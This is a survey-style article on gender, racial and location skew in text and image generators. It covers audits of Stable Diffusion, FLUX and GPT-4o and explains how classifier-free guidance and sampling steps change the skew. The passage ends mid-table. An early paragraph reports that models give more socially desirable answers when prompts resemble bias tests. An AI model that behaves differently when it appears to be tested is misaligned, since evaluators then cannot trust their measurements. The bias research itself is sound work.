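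They measured how much the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" changed between versions of the prompt, using the same total variation distance as Jang and colleagues, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). The average was about 0.5 in most models. Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction, but it barely affected Llama 3.1. Prompts that looked more like a bias test raised the probability of "they" and lowered that of "he". The change for "she" differed by model.

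Gao and Kreiss suggest that models have learned to give more socially desirable answers in contexts that resemble published tests of bias. They stress that models can learn this from training text in which such questions tend to come with neutral answers, without any awareness of being tested. Part of the effect may also be a reasonable response to a different question, since asking for a pronoun is not the same as asking for any word that comes to mind.

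They reproduced the published findings of two existing benchmarks, then reworded the prompts to make gender more prominent. The measured bias shifted significantly and sometimes reversed direction. They also found that counting the pronouns a model chooses exaggerates the effect of wording, compared with measuring the probabilities it assigns to them. If the probability of "he" falls from 51% to 49%, a count of the model's top choices can go from all "he" to none.

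This matters for the persona audit, whose form has fields for gender and ethnicity. Van der Linden and colleagues see the similarity of the four models as a sign of shared causes such as common training data, but they used a single prompt and acknowledge that the models may react to its wording in the same way. They propose comparing prompts that ask for "a typical" engineer with prompts that ask for "a random" one. Another useful check would be to remove the gender and ethnicity fields from the form and infer both from the biography.

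How researchers treat neutral answers can change their main result. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, used prompts such as "My friend is a doctor" and excluded singular "they" from their stereotyping scores because most models used it so often that it would have dominated the results. Finkley and colleagues instead made neutral wording their main subject. They reported 41% male animals, but would have reported 95% if they had excluded neutral wording.

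### What equal counts leave alone

Suppose a developer solved the problem of counts, and a model made exactly half of its doctors women. The probability that a doctor in a story is a woman and has some trait, such as being kind, is a product:

P(woman, kind | doctor) = P(woman | doctor) × P(kind | woman, doctor)

Balancing the number of men and women sets each group's share to 50%, but it can leave the model's descriptions of them unchanged. A model that calls 60% of female doctors kind and 20% of male ones could keep doing so, and readers would then see the contrast more often.

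Earlier research found similar contrasts. Finkley and colleagues cite a study by Lucy and Bamman in which GPT-3, a 2020 model, mostly described female characters by their appearance and associated male characters with power. They also cite Mickel and colleagues, who found that models still describe women and men differently even when they show more women. Chen and colleagues recount a study by Wan and colleagues, which found that recommendation letters by ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open assistant, used more words like "kind" for women and more words like "expert" for men.

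Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Nghiem and colleagues in which language models picked the best candidates for 40 occupations from lists of names. The models significantly preferred White men's names. This result can't be compared directly with that of the story experiment, which used different models and tasks. But the two results show why a surplus of women in generated fiction is no evidence that women would do well when a model screens applicants.

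Direct questions can miss such preferences, because a model may reject a stereotype when asked about it and still follow it in a task that never mentions it. Bai and colleagues found this difference using word associations in "Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations" (*PNAS*, 2025), one of the studies that Gao and Kreiss cite on the subject. An association test might ask a model to pair men's and women's names with words for home and career, without asking it directly about working women.

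Gao and Kreiss also cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Hofmann and colleagues on covert stereotypes triggered by dialect. Spelling and grammar can suggest a writer's race or region even if the text mentions neither. Balancing the people in a model's stories does not address this, because the model may stereotype the person who wrote the prompt.

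## How image models fill in what a prompt leaves out

An image generator can leave far fewer details about a person unspecified than a language model can. Given the prompt "a photo of a doctor", it has to draw a face with some skin color and apparent age, clothing, and a room, even though the prompt mentions none of these.

Image generators sometimes leave a person's gender unclear, for example by showing them in a surgical mask or from behind. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, researchers generated 3.2 million images from prompts about "a person" and similar neutral phrases, and kept 71% of them. They removed images that showed nobody, nobody with a clear gender, or men and women together, along with every prompt that left too few usable images. Most of the generated images clearly showed only one gender, although the prompts didn't specify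 any.

### What the text encoder contributes

Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the image network, comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures paired with captions. CLIP turns any picture or text into a vector (a list of numbers), and its training brings the vectors of matching pictures and captions close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

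cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Seshadri and colleagues used it to label the gender of faces by comparing each picture with the texts "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". It can also compare texts with each other. If the vector for "doctor" is closer to "man" than to "woman", the encoder has linked doctors with men before the image network generates anything.

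Developers often leave the encoder unchanged while they train the image network, so the encoder keeps its associations. In their survey, Smith and colleagues call the encoder the first entry point for bias. They argue that if it links "doctor" with men, it restricts the picture before generation begins.

The text encoder probably matters less for common words, because the image network learns from real pictures as well as the encoder's vectors. If 40% of the pictures captioned "doctor" showed women, the network would learn to draw women about 40% of the time for that caption, wherever its vector lay. An ideal network needs only a different vector for each prompt. The encoder should matter more for unusual prompts, because it determines which familiar prompts they resemble. A network that has seen few pictures of marine engineers will draw them like sailors or like mechanics, depending on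 which vector is closer to the one for "marine engineer".

Associations can also override what a prompt does specify. Smith and colleagues cite work by Malakouti and Kovashka in which models given prompts such as "boy feeding woman" drew a woman feeding a boy. The failure could arise in the encoder, which may represent both scenes almost identically, or in the image network. Seshadri and colleagues could not determine how much each component contributed to the gender skew in Stable Diffusion, partly because CLIP's training data are not public.

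Smith and colleagues also blame the other components. They write that the image network often exaggerates skews in its data to minimize its training loss. However, a diffusion model that minimized its loss perfectly would reproduce the distribution of its training pictures, just as an ideal language model would reproduce the frequencies in its text. Any exaggeration must come from imperfect learning or from how the system generates pictures after training. They also suggest that compressing images may discard details that are rare in the training data, such as some skin tones and facial structures. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements.

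### Early audits and their baselines

Researchers began counting who appears in generated pictures soon after image generators became widely available. Several audits from 2023 compared the pictures with the American workforce. According to a survey by Smith and colleagues, Bianchi and colleagues found that generated images underrepresented women and minorities in high-status occupations. Seshadri and colleagues report that the stereotypes persisted even when Bianchi's team used prompts that contradicted them. Naik and Nushi compared images of 43 occupations with workforce figures and found that only eight were within 5%.

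Luccioni and colleagues avoided assigning a gender or race to each generated person, since an invented person has no actual identity. Instead, they varied the words for gender and ethnicity in their prompts and studied how the images changed. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) summarize the study as finding that the images reflected American labor demographics but consistently underrepresented marginalized groups. This conclusion is milder than Naik and Nushi's, although both studies compared their images with the American workforce.

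None of these comparisons can show whether a model amplified the bias in its training data. Friedrich and colleagues did compare Stable Diffusion with its training data, LAION, in a 2023 paper mainly about reducing bias, and concluded that the model amplified the bias. They chose training pictures by their similarity to the prompt, while Seshadri and colleagues chose theirs by caption, which let them check whether the captions and prompts were comparable.

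### When prompts and captions do not match

Seshadri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which were both trained on the 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs in LAION-5B. For each of 62 occupations, they took a random 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. They compared the share of women in these with the share in the pictures generated from each of four prompts:

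- "A photo of the face of an engineer"
- "A portrait photo of an engineer"
- "A photo of an engineer smiling"
- "A photo of an engineer at work"

On the amplification measure introduced earlier, the gender split in version 1.4's images was 12.57 percentage points further from even than the split in its training data, averaged over occupations and prompts. If women were in 30% of the training pictures for a typical occupation, they would be in about 17% of the generated ones.

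But the captions matched the prompts poorly, and the mismatch seen for engineers was common across occupations. On average, 59.5% of captions stated a gender, and caption writers tended to state the less common gender more often. For example, they stated it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male mechanics.

The same occupation word could also mean different things in captions and prompts. In LAION, "president" could refer to the president of Planned Parenthood, a business association or a cricket board. Given the prompt "A photo of the face of a president", Stable Diffusion mostly drew heads of state, often American ones. An increase in the share of men from the training images to the generated ones would partly reflect this narrower meaning.

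Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions closer to the prompts. They tried removing captions that stated a gender, keeping only the 500 captions per occupation most similar to each prompt, and doing both. They measured similarity with a separate text model so that the selection would not depend on the associations in Stable Diffusion's own encoder. Average cosine similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704. For "president", the selected captions mostly described world leaders.

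| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| No stated gender | 8.66 points | 7.97 points |
| Most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points | 6.01 points |
| Most similar and no stated gender | 4.35 points | 3.59 points |

Closer matching removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4, without any change to the generated pictures. The remaining amplification depended heavily on the prompt. It was 1.11 points for "the face of" and 3.06 for "smiling", neither significantly different from zero. It was 4.05 points for "at work" and 8.72 for "a portrait photo", both significant.

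Wording also affected the pictures. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. An audit that used only one of these prompts could therefore be wrong about which gender the model shows by default.

In a final test, Seshadri and colleagues used the model's training captions as prompts and generated ten pictures from each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, though it was 2.05 points for captions that didn't state a gender.

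### Short prompts still get the default

The study shows that much of the apparent amplification came from comparing prompts with dissimilar captions, but not whether Stable Diffusion adds skew of its own when a prompt gives no indication of gender.

The figure of 0.68 is weaker evidence on this than it looks, because when a caption stated a gender, the generated person matched the gender in the training picture 98.41% of the time. If 25 of 100 captions clearly describe women and 75 clearly describe men, even a system that turned every 75/25 chance into 90/10 would still draw 25 women, because the captions leave it nothing to exaggerate. Captions without a stated gender are a better test, but many still contain clues, such as one in the study that describes a "muscular bearded athlete". The results for short prompts matched with similar captions address the question more directly, and they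 range from about 1 to 9 points depending on wording. Some of that may be due to guidance, a setting that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more strongly but reduces variety.

How to fix the model depends on where the skew comes from. If it comes from caption writers who mention gender mainly when it is unusual, the training data need to change. If the generation process adds it, a developer can change that process without new data.

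Whether the model amplified the imbalance in its training data matters less to users. Most of them type short prompts, so they get the lopsided proportions that go with captions that don't specify traits such as gender.

### Who bakes and who mows the lawn

Most audits have studied occupations, where workforce statistics provide an obvious comparison. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* covers 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places and 500 objects as well as 575 occupations. The activities came from American crowd workers who described things they had recently done.

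Five open models from 2024, all versions of Flux or Stable Diffusion, generated 200 pictures for each prompt. The researchers cropped each picture to the person before another model labeled the person's gender, so that background objects such as a lawnmower could not influence the label. They grouped similar prompts and averaged the share of women across the five models.

In the generated images, women made up about 88% of the people caring for babies, 85% of those doing crafts, 83% of those shopping and 76% of those baking. They made up about 13% of the people watching television, 9% of those playing computer games, 8% of those maintaining cars and 3% of those mowing lawns. Women made up 2% of the people in one group of activities because prompts meant to be neutral mistakenly included the word "son".

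Some of these differences match real habits in direction. The study cites research in which women typically do the grocery shopping and men typically mow the lawn. Computer games are a clearer case of a stereotype, because other research cited in the study found that the idea of gamers as mostly male is more stereotype than reality. Even when the direction is right, that doesn't show that the size of the difference is accurate, and few surveys would find that men do 97% of the mowing.

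When the prompt gave only a place, as in "a person in the library", the pictures leaned further towards men. Women were the majority in only a few groups of places, including schools (68%), childcare settings (60%) and shops (55%). They were 7% of the people in places connected with cars and 10% in those connected with shipping. A library or a parking lot gives little reason to expect either gender, so this pattern suggests that the models treat a man as the default person.

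All five models produced similar proportions. But they come from only two model families, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general pattern than it would be if all five had been developed independently.

### Race, income and place

Porikli and Porikli looked at race, age and body type as well as gender. They generated about 50 pictures for each of 160 topics with both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Flux-1, and had people label them. For occupations, they compared high-income roles, such as doctor, CEO and engineer, with low-income ones, such as janitor, waiter and farmer.

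| People in the pictures | High-income roles | Low-income roles |
|---|---|---|
| White, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70% | 43% |
| Latino, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3% | 32% |
| Black, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12% | 17% |
| Men, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94% | 85% |
| Men, Flux-1 | 98% | 79% |

The table shows a large contrast for Latino people, but there is also a contrast in the actual American workforce. As the audit of written profiles showed, Hispanic people make up 52% of housekeepers and 5.4% of biological scientists in the United States, according to official figures. The table therefore shows that Stable Diffusion associates race with income, but not that it exaggerates the association.

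Flux-1 showed no comparable racial contrast between well-paid and badly paid jobs because it drew mostly White people for both. A test that measured only that contrast would rate the newer model as an improvement, even though it drew almost no one of any other race.

Workforce figures can't explain some other results. When Stable Diffusion drew actions that Porikli and Porikli classed as negative, such as fighting, 45% of the people were Black, compared with 16% for positive actions, such as studying. The Latino share rose from 3% for positive emotions to 33% for negative ones. In pictures of families, 90% of the people were White when the description was positive and 29% when it was negative. Both models drew a Middle Eastern person for more than 90% of prompts about terrorists.

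Poverty itself is harder to isolate because the study pools "poor" with other negative attributes, such as "ignorant". The White share was almost the same for negative attributes (81%) as for positive ones (79%), but an opposite link for another word could hide a link between "poor" and a particular race. Body type and gender differed much more. In Stable Diffusion's pictures, about nine in ten people with negative attributes were men, and 29% were overweight, compared with 7% of those with positive attributes.

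Image models also fill in a location when the prompt doesn't give one. Naik and Nushi found that everyday scenes from such prompts often resembled the United States or Germany. Porikli and Porikli found that Flux-1 gave "people getting married" Western settings and drew almost every smiling baby as White. The training captions are a likely cause, at least for Stable Diffusion, since its developers used the English part of LAION-5B. An English caption is more likely to come from an English-speaking country, and someone who photographs a local wedding has no reason to mention the country.

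Naming a place in the prompt can bring in a different stereotype. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* cites research in which models portrayed national identities poorly and produced overly sexualized images of women, particularly for regions in the Global South. Naming a food can have a similar effect. Flux-1 mainly drew White men, often with beards and hats, for "a person making pizza" and Asian women for "a person making sushi". Those examples come from a handful of pictures, which is too few to measure the pattern.

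### The same job in another setting

Audits usually use prompts that name only an occupation, while many real prompts add a setting or an activity. In *ContextBias* (August 2026), Kolli, Emami and colleagues tested whether these details weaken the usual associations. They wrote 18 prompts for each of 92 occupations. Some named only the occupation, some added a related place and activity, and others added an unrelated place and activity, such as a doctor exercising in a park. Four open models generated ten pictures per prompt, 66,240 in total, and GPT-5-mini labeled 30 features of each picture.

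Gender hardly changed with the setting for many of the jobs they highlight. The table gives each model's share of pictures with the usual gender across all three kinds of prompt:

| Occupation | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer (women) | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Nurse (women) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Carpenter (men) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
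| Mechanic (men) | 99% | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| Politician (men) | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

These rows are examples of persistent associations, so they don't describe all 92 occupations. They show that newer models, including one from outside the Flux and Stable Diffusion families, still depict people in some jobs as almost all one gender.

Kolli and colleagues interpret persistence as a failure to adapt to context. This makes sense for tools and clothes, since a welder doesn't need gloves at the beach, but less sense for gender, since a mechanic is just as likely to be a man at the beach as in the garage. Even a model with realistic gender proportions would keep them when the setting changed, so the near-total gender shares are more of a concern than their stability.

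Their other main finding needs similar care. They measure how concentrated a feature is with a score they call bias intensity:

BI = 1 − H / log k

H is the entropy of the feature's distribution and k is the number of possible labels. A BI of 0 means the labels are evenly spread, and 1 means every picture has the same label. Across the pooled pictures of all occupations, average BI rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings. When BI was calculated for each occupation and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

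Adding a setting to prompts can lower the BI of each occupation while raising the BI of all the pictures pooled together. Suppose that nurses always appear in hospitals and chefs always in kitchens. With hospital, kitchen and park as the possible labels, each occupation has a BI of 1, but the pooled pictures are split between two places and score only 0.37. Now suppose prompts put both occupations in a park, and 90% of the pictures show one. Each occupation's score falls to 0.70, while the pooled score rises to 0.64 because most pictures now show the same place. Kolli and colleagues likewise conclude from their results that unrelated settings pull different occupations towards a shared default without making any single occupation more stereotyped.

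The labels are reasonably reliable. Three people also labeled 1,200 of the pictures, and their consensus agreed with the labeling model on 83% of labels. But unlike the researchers who cropped each picture to the person, Kolli and colleagues gave the model the whole picture, so a wrench might have influenced the gender it assigned. They acknowledge that the model's associations with occupations could affect its labels.

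Results for age can depend heavily on the labels used. The BI for age was 0.978, meaning nearly everyone in the four models' pictures fell into the same age range. But people labeling Flux-1 pictures for Porikli and Porikli classed 52% of those in high-income roles as seniors. The two studies used different prompts and age categories, and a broad enough category could include almost any working adult.

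### OpenAI's own figures

Outside researchers can generate millions of pictures with open models, but doing the same with a commercial system is expensive, and the developer may change the system without notice. Figures published by developers are therefore useful, even though the developers choose the tests.

OpenAI released its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* with GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. The generator is autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, each depending on the earlier ones, as a language model produces text. The addendum compares it with DALL·E 3, a diffusion model, using prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers.

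| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Women, individuals | 14% | 21% |
| Women, groups | 35% | 44% |
| White people, individuals | 90% | 67% |
| Black people, individuals | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people, individuals | 7% | 2% |
| Latino people, individuals | 1% | 5% |
| Light skin, individuals | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin, individuals | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-4o is less biased than DALL·E 3 on all of its metrics, but acknowledges that the output still favors men. The conclusion holds on its main metrics, which reward variety. The table also shows that East Asian people appeared less often in GPT-4o's images than in DALL·E 3's, and that neither model drew people with very dark skin often enough to register.

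The overall share of 21% women is usually a poor guide to what a user will see when repeating one prompt, such as asking for a doctor five times. OpenAI generated 20 pictures per prompt, and only 46% of the prompts for individuals produced both men and women. If every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman in each picture, the probability of 20 men in a row would be 0.79²⁰, or about 1%, so almost every prompt would have produced both.

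Average entropy leads to the same conclusion. On OpenAI's scale from 0 (one gender) to 1 (equal shares), GPT-4o scored 0.27 for individuals, which corresponds to a split of about 95/5. If every prompt had produced a 79/21 split, the score would have been 0.74, so most of the women must come from a limited number of prompts that produce mainly women. DALL·E 3 varied gender even less, with an entropy of 0.17 and mixed results for 35% of prompts.

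Groups were far more balanced. GPT-4o's entropy for them was 0.95, and every group prompt produced both men and women. Both models may have learned to vary the people within one picture, but each request for a single person draws from the same lopsided probabilities. GPT-4o showed a similar difference in text. It could describe a 70/30 split accurately, but gave the same answer each time it had to sample from that split. The comparison between groups and individuals isn't exact, because OpenAI's prompts for the two may involve different kinds of people.

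OpenAI says there is no single correct balance, and it doesn't compare its results with a population. If each worker is counted in only one group, the American workforce is about 60% White, 12% Black, 7% Asian and 19% Hispanic. Compared with that workforce, GPT-4o's pictures of individuals overrepresented Black people and greatly underrepresented Latino people. Some of the Latino gap may come from labeling, since many people who identify as Hispanic would look White to the person or software labeling the pictures. The American workforce also isn't an obvious target for a product with users around the world. OpenAI eventually aims to adapt pictures of unspecified people to the user's location.

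OpenAI also tested prompts for which it expected no demographic variation, such as "The founding fathers". GPT-4o's pictures matched the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3's. The test also included "A stereotypical Indian person", where a model gets credit for following the stereotype because the user asked for one. A model can score well on this test and still have strong defaults elsewhere, since one that always drew White men would do very well on the founding fathers prompt.

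In the addendum, OpenAI said it planned to use more diverse examples in post-training and to track progress with the same metrics. Its later cards, the *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), report how often the systems produce or block forbidden content, such as sexual or violent images, but not who appears in ordinary images.

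Google's recent model cards also lack demographic results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) rate the models on skills such as editing photographs and making infographics. Google DeepMind says on its page for Gemini 3 Pro Image that it evaluates representation, so the missing figures are not evidence that developers have stopped testing. But without them, outsiders can't tell whether the newer systems have improved on GPT-4o's 21% women.

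## How guidance and sampling steps change the skew in image models

Some of the skew in generated pictures may arise after training. Whoever runs an image generator chooses how strongly it follows the prompt and how many steps it takes to remove the noise, and either setting can change the share of women in the pictures even though the network stays the same.

### Two predictions at every step

Guidance, or classifier-free guidance in full, needs a network that works with or without a prompt. During training, developers blank out the prompt in a random fraction of cases, so the network learns both tasks. To generate a picture, the system runs the network twice at each denoising step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

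s = s_cond + w(s_cond − s_uncond)

Each s is a score, the direction in which a small change would make the noisy image more probable. The system computes it by flipping the sign of the predicted noise and rescaling it. At w = 0 the system uses only the prediction made with the prompt, and at w = 2 it adds twice the difference between the predictions made with and without the prompt. Many programs state the strength as 1 + w, so Stable Diffusion 1.5's default of 7.5 means w = 6.5.

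Developers accept the loss of variety because guidance makes the pictures much better. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model that draws labeled objects and animals. Guidance of w = 0.5 cut its FID from 9.62 to 2.27. FID is an error score based on how generated images differ from real ones.

### What guidance exaggerates

By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores is the direction that most increases p(c | x), the probability that picture x goes with prompt c. In idealized form, the guided system therefore samples from

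p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x) × p(c | x)^(1 + w)

Suppose men and women are equally common in the training images, but 75% of the engineers are men. A picture of a man is then three times as likely as a picture of a woman to be captioned "engineer". Guidance with weight w raises this ratio to the power 1 + w, so the odds that a generated engineer is a man are 3 to 1 (75%) at w = 0, 9 to 1 (90%) at w = 1, and 27 to 1 (about 96%) at w = 2.

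More generally, if o is the odds of a man among pictures of engineers and o_all the odds among all pictures, the guided odds are

o_w = o × (o / o_all)^w

The table applies this to engineers who are 75% men without guidance:

| Men among all images | Male engineers, w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

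In the top row, guidance has the same effect as a low temperature in a language model. But a low temperature favors whatever is common, while guidance favors whatever is distinctive about the prompt. If 75% of all images showed men, the word "engineer" would carry no information about gender, and guidance would not change the share of men. If 90% did, women would be more common among engineers than in images overall, and guidance would increase their share until they became the majority. The 60% row is closest to most of the counts for LAION.

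Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, saw a majority disappear in a similar way. They trained a small model on pictures of handwritten digits, with each digit shown in its own color 90% of the time. Nines were mostly gray, which is close to the average of all the colors. At w = 12, the model drew no gray nines. Roos and colleagues explain that guidance pushed the colors away from the average and towards the extremes. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* describes a similar effect in one-dimensional data, where guidance pushed samples away from the boundary between two classes.

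The example with engineers assumes that all pictures of men fit the prompt equally well, as do all pictures of women. Real pictures vary, and guidance favors the ones that fit best. In an invented example, every picture of a man fits "engineer" with a strength of 3, while one in ten pictures of women fits with a strength of 10 and the rest with 0. The average is 3 for men and 1 for women, so men are 75% of the unguided pictures. At w = 1, guidance weights pictures by the square of their fit, which averages 9 for men and 10 for women. Women become a narrow majority, but they all look like the one in ten that fit the prompt, perhaps in a hard hat beside a machine.

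*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that the idealized formula preserves the ratio between groups if the strength of fit has the same distribution in each group, but equal averages don't guarantee this.

### Why real sampling departs from the formula

The formula also assumes that the system samples exactly, and its predictions are far off at ordinary settings. At w = 6.5, it predicts that a 75% majority will grow to 99.97%. Kim and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 33 occupations at values of w up to 11.5. Even at the most skewed setting, occupations averaged 32.5 points from an even split, or about 82/18.

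One reason is that the system applies guidance to noisy images. Suppose that at some step, noise makes 30% of the men look like women and 30% of the women look like men. A 75/25 split then looks like 60/40, and guidance with w = 1 sharpens it to 69/31. But the formula's target is 90/10, which would look like 66/34 under the same noise. The guided split is therefore off by three percentage points at this step, and such errors build up from one step to the next.

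Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace this observation to a 2023 paper by Du and colleagues. They also describe how Bradley and Nakkiran showed that two standard samplers produce different distributions from the same guided model, and that neither matches the distribution given by the guidance formula. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in models that fill in masked tokens instead of removing noise.

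These errors differ from the predicted effect in kind as well as in strength. *What does guidance do?* (2024), by Chidambaram and colleagues, studies simple cases in which strong guidance moves samples to the edge of the range that fits the prompt, although people often say that guidance moves pictures towards the most typical example.

Pfrommer and colleagues found an exact solution for another simple case, in which a prompt allows several kinds of picture and the blank prompt gives one broad average. In this case, guidance magnifies what distinguishes each kind of picture from the average and draws the output towards the picture the system would generate if it started from no noise.

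They tested the second effect on a FLUX model with prompts whose unguided pictures split almost evenly, for example between subjects facing left and right. They generated 512 pictures at each setting. As guidance increased, more of the pictures matched a reference picture that the model had generated from noise with its coarse structure removed, which served as a practical substitute for no noise. The idealized formula would predict little change if left-facing and right-facing subjects are also equally common overall. They did not test gender, but if it behaves the same way, guidance could create a default even for a job that the model draws evenly as men and women without guidance.

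The other kind of picture became rarer without disappearing, as their theory predicts. By contrast, *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a toy test in which guidance eliminated a minority completely. The data formed two rings, with 80% on the inner ring and 20% on the outer, and the guided samples covered only the inner one. How much of a minority survives therefore seems to depend on the data and the strength of guidance.

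### Jobs that gain women and jobs that lose them

Although the formula gets the size of the effect wrong, it also predicts that guidance should raise the share of women in pictures of a job if that share is already higher than in all pictures combined, and lower it if it is not. Kim and colleagues first tested this with colored digits, where the digit stood for an occupation and its color, red or green, stood for gender. Red's share ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, and was 50% overall.

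Without guidance, the model's red shares differed from those in the training data by about 2 percentage points. Guidance raised shares above 45% and lowered those below it, close to the predicted turning point of 50%. About two-thirds of the change occurred between the two lowest guidance settings.

They then guided a single diffusion model with separate classifiers, an older method in which a classifier supplies p(c | x). A classifier trained on the original colors and one trained on reversed colors pushed the shares in opposite directions, so the model's own majority does not determine which group grows.

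For Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, they used 25 occupations with US workforce figures and four neutral prompts for each. They compared the share of women at low and high guidance:

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point (share of women) | 61% | 63% |
| Prompts for mostly male jobs where men gained | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Prompts for mostly female jobs where women gained | 70.8% | 39.6% |

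If 55% of FLUX.2's images for a job show women at low guidance, that share would thus tend to fall as guidance increases. Kim and colleagues infer that both models draw mostly women without a prompt. This surprised them, since web images lean male, but they could not investigate further because neither model's training data are public. A model that leans towards women overall can therefore draw a larger share of men for most jobs at the settings people use.

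To test their explanation, they shifted the blank prompt towards men, which lowered the turning points to 52% and 50%. The gap in amplification between the two sides of the turning point also shrank, from 3.8 to 0.3 points on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2. This is good evidence that the prediction without a prompt helps determine which gender gains. But the turning points measure the overall share only indirectly, so counting people in pictures generated without a prompt would be a more direct check.

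Different neutral prompts for the same job could start on opposite sides of the turning point, so guidance pushed some towards men and others towards women. This may have contributed to the large differences between "the face of" and "a portrait photo" prompts in the earlier comparison with LAION.

When there are more than two groups, it is harder to predict how each group's share will change from which group is in the majority. Kim and colleagues sorted Stable Diffusion 3's pictures into four racial groups and found that guidance increased the majority's share in pictures of authors but reduced it in pictures of singers and scientists. In pictures of photographers, the shares of two groups grew.

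Once guidance is strong, increasing it further may change little. In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 over a wide range of guidance settings. The model consistently depicted lawyers as male and librarians as female, while its scientists stayed near an even split. The researchers averaged CLIP's gender scores instead of counting people, so the results show the direction of the skew better than its size.

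### More steps, fewer women lawyers

Roos and colleagues varied both guidance and the way the sampler removes noise. They trained small models on pictures of digits and faces with a known skew, defined as the share of pictures that match the stereotype. The stereotype linked a digit to a color in the digit data, and youth to women and old age to men in the face data.

The models' output was less skewed than the training data at low guidance and with fewer steps, but more skewed at high guidance. The face results are hard to interpret because the paper gives the skew of the training data as 95% in some places and 99.5% in others. An output skew of 97% would be amplification by the first figure and a reduction by the second. The digit results, which don't have this problem, show both reduction and amplification.

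They also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of sampling steps, from 6 to 250. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. An automatic score for picture quality rose at first but soon leveled off, while the share of men kept increasing.

Roos and colleagues had only 673 usable pictures at 250 steps, so a 1.3% share would be about nine women. The 6-step rate would have given about 34, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Labeling errors are a more serious concern. Pictures made in very few steps are rougher, and mistaking 4% of the men for women would produce most of the difference. But rough pictures would not explain why the skew toward men kept growing after picture quality had leveled off. Roos and colleagues had no training-data figure for lawyers, so the result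 shows that the number of steps affects the skew, but not that the model amplified its data.

In the digit experiments, adding more fresh noise during generation increased the skew, contrary to the researchers' first hypothesis that it would reduce the skew by helping the model reach rare pictures. The number of steps had an effect only when the sampler added noise. Noise made little difference at the very start, before the color had formed, or near the end, when the color was already fixed.

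They suggest that fresh noise makes a picture jump from one path to another. Most paths lead to the majority color, so a jump will probably land on one of those, and every extra step is another chance to jump. The account needs a stronger assumption than it first appears to. If 90% of paths lead to the majority and a jump lands on a random path, the moves in each direction cancel out:

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9

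The majority grows only if a picture on a minority path is more than nine times as likely to switch as a picture on a majority path. Roos and colleagues assume switches towards the majority are more likely but did not measure the rates.

In theory, samplers that add different amounts of noise all produce the same distribution of images if the network's predictions are exact and the steps are small enough. Pfrommer and colleagues set out this standard result. The extra skew must therefore come from guidance, errors in the network, or steps that are too large.

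Jumps cannot explain the main result for lawyers either, because that sampler added no noise after the start. The result fits better with another of the researchers' suggestions, that a sampler taking few steps makes large numerical errors early on, which may move some pictures away from the majority before later steps repair the details. If so, using fewer steps produces more women because the sampler follows the model less accurately.

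### Generation without a prompt

If guidance caused all of the amplification, models without prompts or guidance should match the skew in their training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, tested such models on about 200,000 celebrity portraits and a large collection of fashion photographs. They generated 10,000 images from each saved version of a model and used the same classifier to label the generated images and held-out real images.

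They then measured how far the frequency of each attribute had moved, in percentage points:

| Kind of attribute | Portraits | Fashion |
|---|---|---|
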